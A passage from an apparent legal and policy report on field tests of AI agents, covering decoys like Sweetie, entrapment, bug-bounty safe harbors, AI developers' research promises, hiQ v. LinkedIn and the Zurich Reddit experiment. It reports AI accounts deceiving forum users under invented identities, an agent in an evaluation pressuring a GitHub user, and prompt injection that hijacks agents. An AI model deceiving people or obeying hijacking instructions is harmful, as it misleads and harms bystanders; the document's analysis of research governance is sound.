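In 2013 the Dutch branch of the children's charity Terre des Hommes ran a decoy operation without a scheme of this kind. Its staff entered online chat rooms as Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old girl from the Philippines, to expose men who pay children to perform sexual acts on webcam. More than 20,000 people approached her over about ten weeks. The charity used details the men revealed to identify 1,000 of them, in 71 countries, who had offered money, and gave the information to the police.

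The following year an Australian became the first person convicted after talking to Sweetie. But Europol, the EU's police agency, had said of the project that such criminal investigations should be left to the police. The charity had shown how common the crime was, but it had also built files on named suspects, which goes well beyond measuring how a market works.

Terre des Hommes then commissioned Sweetie 2.0, a chatbot that could hold many text conversations at once. The charity's plans led to a comparative study by researchers at Leiden and Tilburg universities. The resulting book, *Sweetie 2.0* (van der Hof, Georgieva, Schermer and Koops, 2019), examines whether a man commits an offence if the child doesn't exist, whether the police may use such software, and whether courts would accept its evidence. The answers differed between countries. A Dutch court had acquitted a man of grooming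 because the supposed girl was an adult police officer, but since March 2019 Dutch law has expressly covered people who approach a virtual child.

### Entrapment and working for the police

Entrapment happens when agents of the state induce someone to commit a crime that they wouldn't otherwise have committed. In the United States, entrapment is a defence if the person wasn't already predisposed to commit the crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for ordering child abuse images after government agents had spent more than two years sending him letters and surveys under false names. English courts can halt a prosecution if the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to break the law. The European Court of Human Rights requires undercover officers to stay essentially passive when they investigate.

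These rules protect the suspect. Complying with them doesn't give the operator immunity, but it matters if the operator wants the police to use the results. A chatbot can repeat the same behaviour in thousands of conversations, so if its instructions make it coax hesitant people into an offer, defence lawyers could raise entrapment in every resulting case. CHATTERBOX reduces this risk by waiting for scammers to write first.

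Entrapment generally concerns the state, so a purely private decoy is less likely to count as entrapment. In 2018 the English Court of Appeal overturned a judge's decision to halt a case in which a private group had posed as a 14-year-old girl. But a private group can count as acting for the state if police officers direct its work. In *M.M. v. Netherlands* (2003), a woman recorded telephone calls from her husband's lawyer after the police suggested it and connected the recorder. The European Court of Human Rights held that the state was responsible and had violated the lawyer's right to privacy.

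American courts look at similar facts when deciding whether a private search counts as a government search. They ask whether officials encouraged or knowingly accepted the search, and whether the private party meant to help them. A charity's legal duties can matter too. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as part of the government when it opened a suspect's email, largely because of the special duties and powers Congress had given it.

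Contacting the police has risks as well as benefits. An operator who describes a planned study to them probably remains a private researcher, but one who accepts a list of suspects from a detective and then adjusts the agent's questions to produce evidence may be acting for the state.

### Certainty at the price of delay

The table compares the arrangements by what each one permits.

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who decides | What is permitted | What follows |
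|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug research registration | The researcher | The DEA, with health officials for Schedule I | Holding and studying specified drugs | Records, inspections and annual renewal |
| GAO covert testing | Usually Congress | GAO | Undercover tests by GAO staff | Agency comments and a report |
| 1918 influenza orders | The MIT team | The FBI, informally | Nothing that was otherwise illegal | Private warnings, then publication |
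| British AI testing | Developers, charities or others | The Secretary of State | Specified offences, once regulations exist | Conditions, possible fees and fines |
| Sweetie | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Information given to the police |

Formal permission gives researchers more certainty than a good motive does, because they know before they start which acts are allowed. A university can show the written permission to its insurer, and a junior researcher doesn't have to guess how a prosecutor will judge the work.

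Advance permission can also be slow, as the British scheme shows. More than a year after the announcement, developers had released many new models, but the power to protect testers still seemed unused. A scheme that needed separate approval for each model would fall further behind. Authorizing an institution for a class of tests would be faster, but officials would then have to trust the institution to judge individual experiments.

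The narrowness of these permissions is easier to defend, since nobody should receive a general licence to handle abuse images or buy drugs. But a field test usually raises several legal issues at once. The DEA can't permit an operator to break a marketplace's terms, and a British authorization for image testing wouldn't excuse unauthorized access to a computer.

The harder problem is that researchers would depend on officials' goodwill. Section 111 expressly allows an authorization to be withdrawn but, unlike section 110 on age checks for pornography, doesn't mention appeals. A rejected applicant could ask a court to review the decision, but would probably lose months even if they won. Officials may also hesitate to approve a test that could expose their own failures. Esvelt told the Senate that agencies that fund risky biological research shouldn't regulate themselves, and proposed an independent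 board that includes members of the public. The same reasoning supports giving decisions about field tests to a body that doesn't run the defences being tested.

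## Bug bounty terms and AI developers' promises

A permit from a government agency doesn't stop a private company from suing. The company can promise not to, and many companies already make this promise to security researchers who follow their rules. The promise usually comes with a bug bounty, a programme in which an organization invites outsiders to find flaws in its systems and pays for reports. In a field test, the platform where the agent acts and the developer of the model inside the agent could each make a useful promise.

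### What the clauses promise

Many companies use a standard text, HackerOne's 2022 *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*. It protects good-faith security research, which it defines in the same terms as the Justice Department's charging policy, including the strict word "solely". GitHub and IBM wrote their own terms, which make similar promises with different limits.

The most valuable clause declares the research authorized. It can help researchers against prosecutors as well as the company, because a hacking charge requires proof that the access was unauthorized, which is hard to show when the owner has publicly authorized it. GitHub's clause names the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the California hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity.

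Companies also promise not to take legal action. Under HackerOne's text, the company will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the applications in scope. GitHub extends its promise to "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. That could help an operator whose agent breaks the rules, but GitHub alone decides whether a violation was accidental, and it gives weight to whether the researcher asked first.

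In its guidance to customers, HackerOne advises against this kind of discretion. It wants companies and researchers to agree on what counts as good faith, and to look to common practice if they can't. It also says a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. But this is advice, and the statement companies adopt includes neither rule.

A third clause waives conflicting terms of service. Without it, a researcher could have permission to probe a system and still breach a contract that prohibits probing. HackerOne's text waives any restriction that conflicts with good-faith security research, while GitHub's waiver applies only to research that follows its bounty rules.

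The company promises that if someone else sues the researcher, it will make it known that the researcher followed its policy. It doesn't promise to pay for a lawyer. GitHub expressly refuses to defend or indemnify researchers, but it offers them some confidentiality. If a report affects another company's service, GitHub shares the details only after that company has promised in writing not to sue the researcher or contact the police. GitHub also withholds the researcher's name unless the researcher agrees in writing to share it, though a court could order GitHub to hand over information.

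### Exclusions for deception and automation

IBM (2025) does not authorize social engineering, such as phishing, or "any other non-technical vulnerability testing". GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* prohibit social engineering against its employees and users. HackerOne's standard text does not list prohibited methods, but it protects only researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines, which may prohibit deception.

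The agent that pressured a volunteer on GitHub in AISI's evaluation was deceiving a GitHub user, so an operator who had ordered the deception could not have relied on the bounty terms.

Companies have good reasons to exclude deception from their bug bounty terms. Their staff and customers haven't agreed to be deceived, and showing that an employee will click on a link seldom gives engineers anything to fix. But deception is central to most field tests, so the exclusion removes much of the protection that an operator needs.

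Using an agent can itself break a programme's terms. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (pwnkit, 2026) examined 590 programmes on HackerOne, 171 of which had adopted the Gold Standard. Of the 590, 131 banned automated testing, 198 discouraged or restricted it, 259 didn't mention it, and two expressly allowed it. The counts are rough because the policies were classified by keyword search, and the audit comes from the makers of an AI tool that hunts for security flaws, who have an interest in the subject. Still, an operator clearly can't assume that permission to test includes permission to use an agent.

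Some conditions are also harder for an agent to meet than for a person. IBM requires researchers to stop and notify it immediately if they come across sensitive data, including personal information. A person usually recognises a customer's bank details on sight. An operator would have to make sure that the agent also recognises them and stops before copying them into its log.

### Why the promise binds only the company that makes it

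A company can authorize access only to computers it controls, and it can give up only its own right to sue. GitHub and HackerOne both warn researchers of this. If a researcher's AI agent is testing a company's website and follows a link to a payment firm's server, the company cannot authorize what the agent does there.

The company also cannot waive its customers' rights. A marketplace might forgive a researcher for seeing shoppers' messages, but the shoppers could still bring privacy claims. Prosecutors can also charge offences that don't depend on the company's permission, such as drug possession.

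The promise probably binds the company itself. An American court might treat it as a contract, or refuse to let the company sue someone who reasonably relied on it. The researcher would still have to show that they met its conditions, which is harder if the company reserved the right to judge their good faith.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

The Gold Standard covers security flaws, so it leaves out much research on harmful AI behaviour. HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 to fill this gap (HackerOne, 2026). It is a voluntary promise that other companies can adopt, alone or alongside the Gold Standard.

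HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines the protected activity as using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". This covers much more than security flaws. It could include a model that agrees to run a scam, even if nobody has broken into anything.

The definition also omits the word "solely", so a second purpose need not disqualify researchers, but they must use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users. That requirement suits a study of whether a model's safeguards work, but it suits a study of scammers less well, since such a study mainly protects potential victims, who may never use the model.

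The researcher must study an AI system owned or controlled by the company that adopts the statement, and must report the research to that company while the programme is active. The company exempts this research from its terms of service and usage policies "on a limited basis", promises not to sue or report the researcher, and offers to confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sues and the researcher asks for help. It doesn't expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open.

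HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement. Companies that adopt the safe harbor display a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check whether a particular company has adopted it. New programmes get the Gold Standard by default, but companies have to switch on the AI version themselves. Adopting either doesn't change a programme's scope, so a chatbot that was off limits remains off limits.

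Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the May 2026 version of its bounty page included neither HackerOne's Gold Standard safe harbor nor the AI version. An older Anthropic programme, now closed to new reports, had only the Gold Standard.

### The 2024 proposal for AI developers

In 2024, before HackerOne published its text, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for a legal safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from account suspensions. Both would cover research on any flaw in the system, including harmful outputs that the developer's terms prohibit users from producing.

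The technical commitment matters because a promise not to sue wouldn't help a team that lost access to its agent in the middle of a six-week conversation.

The proposal was based on a review of seven leading developers' policies and practices. Stanford HAI's summary of the work, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies also discourage research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose problems. The terms are easy to verify, but it is hard to count the studies researchers abandoned because of an implied threat.

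HackerOne cites this work among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbor. The safe harbor's text follows the legal half of the proposal fairly closely. It addresses the technical half only indirectly, because a company that has waived its terms for a study has less reason to suspend the researcher's account.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a later proposal that calls for both commitments and for a shared centre for reporting flaws, because a flaw in one model often appears in others trained in similar ways. An operator who finds that an agent will buy drugs might therefore need to warn several developers, some of which have made neither commitment.

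### What AI developers offer

The broadest evidence on developers' policies comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), which studied 264 companies that sell AI products, using policies published up to August 2025. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of those that did not. Of the 11 policy entries on jailbreaks, three accepted such reports and eight excluded them.

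OpenAI has since invited reports on some kinds of misuse through its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026 for problems that may not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as biological risks.

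The programme also covers ways to bypass OpenAI's controls on automation or evade its account bans. The agent in the platform case does something close to this, but OpenAI invites the research on its own service. A platform can therefore treat weak defences against fake accounts as a flaw and pay researchers to report it.

OpenAI's announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or suspensions. It requires anyone testing the connections between an agent and outside tools to comply with third parties' terms. A researcher who breaks a marketplace's terms during such a test could therefore lose OpenAI's permission as well.

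Anthropic makes an explicit but narrow legal promise. Under its bounty terms of May 2026, it will not take legal action over research if, "in our sole determination", the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The terms don't state that the research is authorized, waive other contract terms or offer support if a third party sues. Inviting the research presumably implies some authorization, but GitHub's wording would give a researcher much more to rely on.

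Anthropic also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. This limits the value of the promise, because researchers mostly want a safe harbor when the law is unclear. If an operator's decoy recorded a call illegally, for instance, Anthropic could argue that the promise no longer applied. If Anthropic changes the policy, flaws reported before the change remain subject to the old version.

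The programme covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Researchers can send jailbreaks and other safety problems to a separate email address, but these are out of scope for the bounty, so its safe harbor probably doesn't cover them. Anthropic has run a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, in which it asked researchers to defeat safeguards it hadn't yet released. Anthropic doesn't invite anyone to try Claude on real scammers under either programme.

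Google, Microsoft and Meta all encouraged reports of AI flaws in August 2025, according to Piao and colleagues. Google had a separate programme for abuse risks, which it said were often inherent in its products' features. It rejected reports of jailbreaks, partly because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Microsoft had published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. Meta excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently.

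Google's first reason makes sense for account security, since a person who jailbreaks their own chatbot hasn't harmed another customer. It makes less sense for fraud, where the scammer also jailbreaks a model in their own session but the victim is someone outside it.

Some developers give selected researchers more access. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside testers. OpenAI commissions the work and may ask some members for only five to ten hours a year. Members have permission to run the tests they're assigned, but they can't easily use that access for a study OpenAI would rather not see.

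### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models includes a promise that covers both lawsuits and suspensions. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

Under Measure 3.5, developers of the most capable models give independent outside evaluators free access and may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or publishing. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account, which would make the measure the closest match to what Longpre and colleagues proposed.

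The evaluators must meet five conditions. They must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission, misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, or use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. They must not use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's bounty terms require researchers to wait for the company's written confirmation before disclosing a flaw, and set no limit on the wait.

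Evaluators also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This could solve a problem for decoy operators, whose models often refused to play the victim.

But the promise in Measure 3.5 protects only evaluators the developer has selected, not researchers who simply open an ordinary account. Each developer publishes its own selection criteria and needs to admit only an "adequate number" of evaluators. It doesn't have to admit any if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed.

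The code is also hard for an evaluator to enforce. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool for showing compliance, so a breach would mainly be a matter between the developer and the regulator. An evaluator probably could not sue over one unless the developer had repeated the promise in the evaluator's access agreement.

Even a selected evaluator would have to show that a field test counts as an evaluation of the model. The measure is meant to help developers assess large-scale dangers from their models, which is not the purpose of a study of how scammers move money.

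### Who can still sue in the three cases

The table assumes that the operator rents a model from a developer that has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor, but few operators can rely on that today.

| Case | Developer's promise | Platform's promise | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Applies if the study tests the model, not just the scammer | None that fits | WhatsApp, the scammer, bystanders and the state |
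| Purchase | May apply until the agent pays | None from the illicit market | The payment firm, anyone harmed and the state |
| Platform | Applies if the study tests the model | May apply if fraud checks are in scope | Shoppers, people whose details the agent used, and the state |

In the decoy case, protection depends on the research question. A team studying whether a model can keep up a false identity for a month is testing the model, and could report a weakness to its developer. If the team instead studies where scammers send their victims' money, it is using the model as a tool, so the developer's promise probably doesn't apply. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, runs a bounty, but chatting with a scammer doesn't reveal a flaw in WhatsApp. Using an open-weight model wouldn't change the operator's position with WhatsApp.

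The purchase case fits the definition of AI research better than the decoy case. If a developer trained its model to refuse drug deals, an agent that agrees to buy pills has produced an unintended outcome. The developer could sensibly waive its usage policy for a test that stops once the agent has the payment address. If the agent pays a dealer, the operator would struggle to show that they designed the test "to avoid any harm". The developer's permission also has no effect on drug law.

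A marketplace could offer much more protection in the platform case. Suppose it screens listings with its own AI system and has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. A fake listing that gets through reveals a potential flaw in a system the marketplace owns, which is what the safe harbor covers. The operator would still need to check that the screening system is in scope and that the programme allows automated accounts, report the result, and remove the listings before anyone pays.

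If the marketplace agreed to these terms, the operator would have permission from the company most likely to object. The developer of the agent's model could still close the operator's account for posting fraudulent listings, unless it had also promised not to. A shopper who spent an evening arranging to collect a sofa that doesn't exist would not have agreed to give up any legal claim.

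## Testing platforms that have not agreed to be tested

A platform that has made no promise to researchers can act against a researcher who breaks its terms, even if the researcher has committed no crime. It can close accounts, send a letter telling the researcher to stop, or sue. Continuing after such a letter can turn a breach of contract into unauthorized access, as *Power Ventures* showed. A lawsuit is slow, but it can end with a court order to stop the study and delete the data.

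### Contract and trespass claims

To win a contract claim, a platform generally has to show that the researcher accepted its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. In the platform case, the researcher can hardly dispute the first two, because the agent accepted the terms twenty times and then broke them. The loss is harder to prove because careful research seldom costs a platform much, which is why Xiao and colleagues expected damages to be near zero. But a court can also issue an injunction ordering the researcher to stop, which would end the study.

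Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which American courts have extended to computer servers. Courts disagree about how much harm the claim requires, and a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022) collects the main cases. In 2000, a federal judge in California thought eBay would probably win against a site that copied its auction listings, even without physical harm to its servers. In 2003, California's highest court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* that the claim requires actual or threatened injury to the property. Twenty accounts posting a few listings each put almost no load on a marketplace's servers, so a trespass claim in California would probably fail. A claim against an agent that requests thousands of pages an hour would be more likely to succeed.

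### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ Labs sold employers analyses of their staff, which it produced by scraping (automatically copying) public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn tolerated this for years, then sent a cease-and-desist letter in May 2017. hiQ went to court and won an injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it.

The Ninth Circuit upheld that injunction in 2019 and again in April 2022. The judges thought that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open without a password, because access to them isn't restricted. They added that a website might still sue for trespass, breach of contract and several other wrongs.

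LinkedIn had brought such claims against hiQ. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that hiQ had been dormant and effectively insolvent since 2019. In August 2022, the trial court dissolved the injunction because hiQ no longer had a business to protect. In November, Judge Edward Chen ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement clearly prohibited scraping and fake accounts, and that hiQ had broken both rules.

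LinkedIn's victory was incomplete, as Neuburger (2022) explains in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping*. Some LinkedIn employees had apparently discussed hiQ's scraping in 2014, and a jury might have decided that LinkedIn gave up its right to object by doing nothing for years. That defence is unlikely to help researchers much, because few field tests run long enough for a platform to notice and tolerate them.

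The ruling on fake accounts matters more for field tests. hiQ had hired freelancers to log in to LinkedIn and check people's identities, and when LinkedIn caught them, they registered under false names. hiQ argued that it wasn't responsible for independent contractors. Judge Chen disagreed because the freelancers had followed hiQ's instructions and acted on its behalf when they logged in. An operator would find it even harder to deny responsibility for an AI agent, which isn't a separate person who could be held liable.

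The fake accounts also undermined hiQ's win under hacking law. LinkedIn told the court that hiQ's main product depended on logged-in accounts as well as public pages, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about public pages didn't cover the whole product.

The two companies settled in December 2022. Under hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), which the court approved, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on using LinkedIn through automated tools or fake identities. It had to delete its LinkedIn data and the software it had built to collect and analyse that data. It also accepted liability for trespass and conceded that LinkedIn could establish civil liability under the hacking statute.

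ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) points out that these concessions set no precedent, because they were part of an agreement. The $500,000 is also a poor guide to what researchers would owe, because the parties agreed on it and no court worked out what hiQ's breach had cost LinkedIn. A university that ran a small study would probably owe far less. An order to delete everything is the more realistic threat, because it could leave researchers with nothing to publish.

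Deleting data too early is also risky. hiQ lost some of its records when it stopped paying for cloud storage, and Judge Chen ruled that a jury could hold the loss against hiQ. If a platform has threatened to sue, operators should therefore speak to a lawyer before deleting transcripts to protect people's privacy.

hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn shows why a good defence to a hacking charge is not enough. LinkedIn needed to win only one of its claims to stop hiQ from scraping. The Ninth Circuit likewise left Amazon free to pursue claims other than hacking against Perplexity.

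### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook disrupted the Ad Observatory, a New York University project on political advertising, without going to court. The project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts and the project's pages and apps, and cut off the team's access to its data-sharing interfaces (Wagner and Nix, 2021, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*).

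Facebook accused the project of using "unauthorized means to access and collect data", according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021). It also said that a 2019 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, required it to act. A Facebook spokesman soon conceded that the agreement did not itself require the company to disable the accounts. He said that it required Facebook to have privacy rules, and that the researchers had broken them (Euronews, 2021).

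Two days after the shutdown, Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. In the letter (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*), he called the company's original explanation inaccurate and said that the agreement "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". He hoped that Facebook wasn't using privacy as a pretext. But he also wrote that settling disputes between Facebook and other parties wasn't the FTC's role, so the researchers still didn't have their accounts back.

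Facebook's privacy concern had some basis, since the volunteers could consent only for themselves. But in a letter to the company, senators asked what evidence it had that the project had exposed anyone who hadn't consented (U.S. Senate, *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021)). The Ad Observatory relied on willing volunteers and studied advertisements, so a researcher who runs twenty false accounts should expect less patience from a platform and less support from officials.

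### AI accounts on Reddit

Platforms sometimes have good reason to object to research. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum to test whether AI could change people's minds about contentious subjects. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than a thousand comments over several months.

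The accounts used invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They also tailored their arguments to what users had written on Reddit, according to BGR. The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, but argued that the subject's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind" anyway. The university had approved the project and at first stood by that decision, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

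Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, removed their comments and prepared formal legal demands. The university then said it was investigating and the results would not be published (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

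The r/changemyview experiment needed ordinary people to persuade, so nearly everyone its agents addressed was a bystander, whereas a decoy meets bystanders only by mistake. Some of them may have discussed sexual assault with an agent they believed was a survivor. This wronged them whether or not anyone can prove a lasting injury, and an apology months later couldn't undo the conversation. The experiment also harmed forum users who never met the agents, because they now have more reason to doubt that they are talking to a person.

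The moderators disputed that the experiment was necessary, noting that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). A study of old posts isn't equivalent, because it can't show how people react to an AI account in a live argument. But the researchers could have tested persuasion on volunteers, and there seems to have been no need to pose as an assault survivor.

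Even people who campaign for independent research on platforms condemned the study. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, "There is no question: this experiment was unethical." Because the researchers decided not to publish their results, users were deceived for very little public benefit.

Lee said that Reddit had detected "many of these fake accounts", which implies that its defences missed others used in the experiment (Deccan Herald, *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects*). Platform tests are meant to find this sort of weakness, but a team could have looked for it with far less intrusive comments.

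### Agents that watch, and an agent that stops

Other researchers have reduced the harm to bystanders by limiting what their agents could do. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues studied how X chooses posts for different users. They ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 invented personalities, and a language model decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

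The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts. Toxic posts were 39% more common in X's recommended feed than in its chronological one, and right-leaning posts were 23% more common. The team also changed an account's apparent age, gender or location while keeping its personality the same. These changes made little difference on average, but they shifted the recommendations in different directions for different personalities. A study of real users could hardly separate the effects of these traits from those of personality, which is a good argument for using false accounts.

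None of the agents wrote a post, so the audit was much less intrusive than the Reddit experiment, but it still left traces on X. The team told the agents to act on at least one post in five. If they did, they liked posts, followed authors or opened replies at least 40,000 times. That is a trivial number for X, but some authors may have gained followers who weren't real people. Morosini and colleagues accept that agents that write posts would need much more careful ethical review.

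The team obtained an exception from its ethics board and worked with a law clinic. The paper overstates *Sandvig* when it says the ruling allowed researchers to break platforms' terms for research. The ruling wouldn't have stopped X from suing for breach of contract, as LinkedIn did.

A similar study of TikTok, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), used 68 accounts to watch, like and bookmark videos on subjects such as vaccines and US politics. It reports that TikTok banned none of the accounts. This suggests that TikTok didn't notice the accounts or didn't mind them, but it doesn't mean the researchers had permission to use them.

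Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) took a more cautious approach in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. Californians have a legal right to ask data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, what data the brokers hold about them. The team sent an agent to 456 brokers' websites to look for designs that make these requests needlessly difficult. The agent found the right form and worked through its fields but stopped before submitting anything, so the brokers had no false requests to process and the agent received nobody's data.

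When a CAPTCHA or a bot detector blocked the agent, the researchers recorded a failure and didn't try to get around it. They also didn't disguise the agent and kept its requests infrequent. These choices greatly weaken any claim for hacking or trespass. A contract claim would also be difficult, because the agent opened no accounts and may never have accepted any terms.

The restraint limited what the researchers could learn. On the 100 sites that people had also checked by hand, the best version of the agent correctly judged whether a given design problem was present 87% of the time, counting only the sites where it finished the task. The results don't cover the sites that blocked the agent, which may differ from the rest. They also don't show whether brokers answer requests, since the agent never sent one.

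| Study | What the agents did | Who could notice | What the design left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment on Reddit | Argued with users under invented identities | Everyone in the discussion | Nothing relevant, but the results were withdrawn |
| Morosini and colleagues on X | Liked posts and followed authors | Authors, slightly | How X treats accounts that write posts |
| Pecher and colleagues on TikTok | Watched, liked and bookmarked videos | Authors, slightly | How TikTok treats accounts that post videos |
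| Sun and colleagues on data brokers | Filled in forms without submitting them | Only the website's owner | Blocked sites and brokers' replies |

The platform case can't copy this restraint completely, because its agent has to publish listings.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

In the EU, researchers can sometimes get a platform's data without its consent. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows this for online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. Fraudulent listings on a large marketplace could qualify.

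The article creates two kinds of access. The first covers data that is already public on the platform. Academics and researchers at nonprofits can apply to the platform for this data, provided they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and request only what they need for their research.

The second covers data that the public can't see, and only vetted researchers can get it. They must meet the same conditions and also belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge. A national regulator vets the application, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, often Ireland, makes the final decision. If it approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can ask only if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would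 seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.

Vetted researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act became available on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The best-known enforcement concerns access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too burdensome for researchers to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. Among other things, the Commission objected to X's terms of service, which prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data.

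That objection limits what a platform can forbid by contract. It would have helped a European academic who did what hiQ did with public profiles, but not hiQ itself, which was a business. However, Article 40 only grants access to data. It doesn't authorize fake accounts, planted listings or any other active test, and a researcher vetted by a regulator for one dataset gets no protection for a separate experiment with agents.

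It also doesn't cover the decoy or purchase cases, because it excludes private messages between a decoy and a scammer, and no illicit market is on the Commission's list.

Data requested under Article 40 could replace part of a platform test. A vetted researcher could ask a large marketplace for its records of fraudulent listings, including how it found each one and how long removal took. Shoppers would not see any fake listings, and the marketplace could not sue the researcher for breaking its terms. But the records would leave out every fraud that the marketplace never noticed. To estimate how many it misses, the researcher would have to plant listings whose status is known in advance, which still requires either getting the marketplace's permission or accepting the risk of a lawsuit.

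## What journalists may and may not do

In the United States, the law protects reporters mainly when they publish. The First Amendment makes it very hard to punish someone for publishing true information about a public matter, but it gives reporters no general exemption from ordinary laws while they gather that information. These limits matter to researchers who plan a field test and may hope to be treated like undercover reporters, who test businesses without their agreement and then publish what they find.

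Journalists may sometimes publish information that someone else obtained illegally, but they must still follow laws that apply to everyone. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host wasn't liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call, because the call concerned a public dispute and he had no part in the recording. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had named a source after their reporters promised him anonymity, and he lost his job. The Court held that he could sue, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone, including the press. The operator of an AI agent gathers the material as well as publishing it, so *Bartnicki* is of limited help.

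### Hidden cameras in a supermarket and a clinic

In 1992, staff at the ABC television programme *PrimeTime Live* heard that the supermarket chain Food Lion was selling spoiled food. Two reporters used false work histories to get jobs there, one as a deli clerk and the other as a trainee meat wrapper. They worked a combined three weeks and secretly recorded about 45 hours of footage. The broadcast appeared to show staff mixing expired beef with fresh beef and putting barbecue sauce on old chicken.

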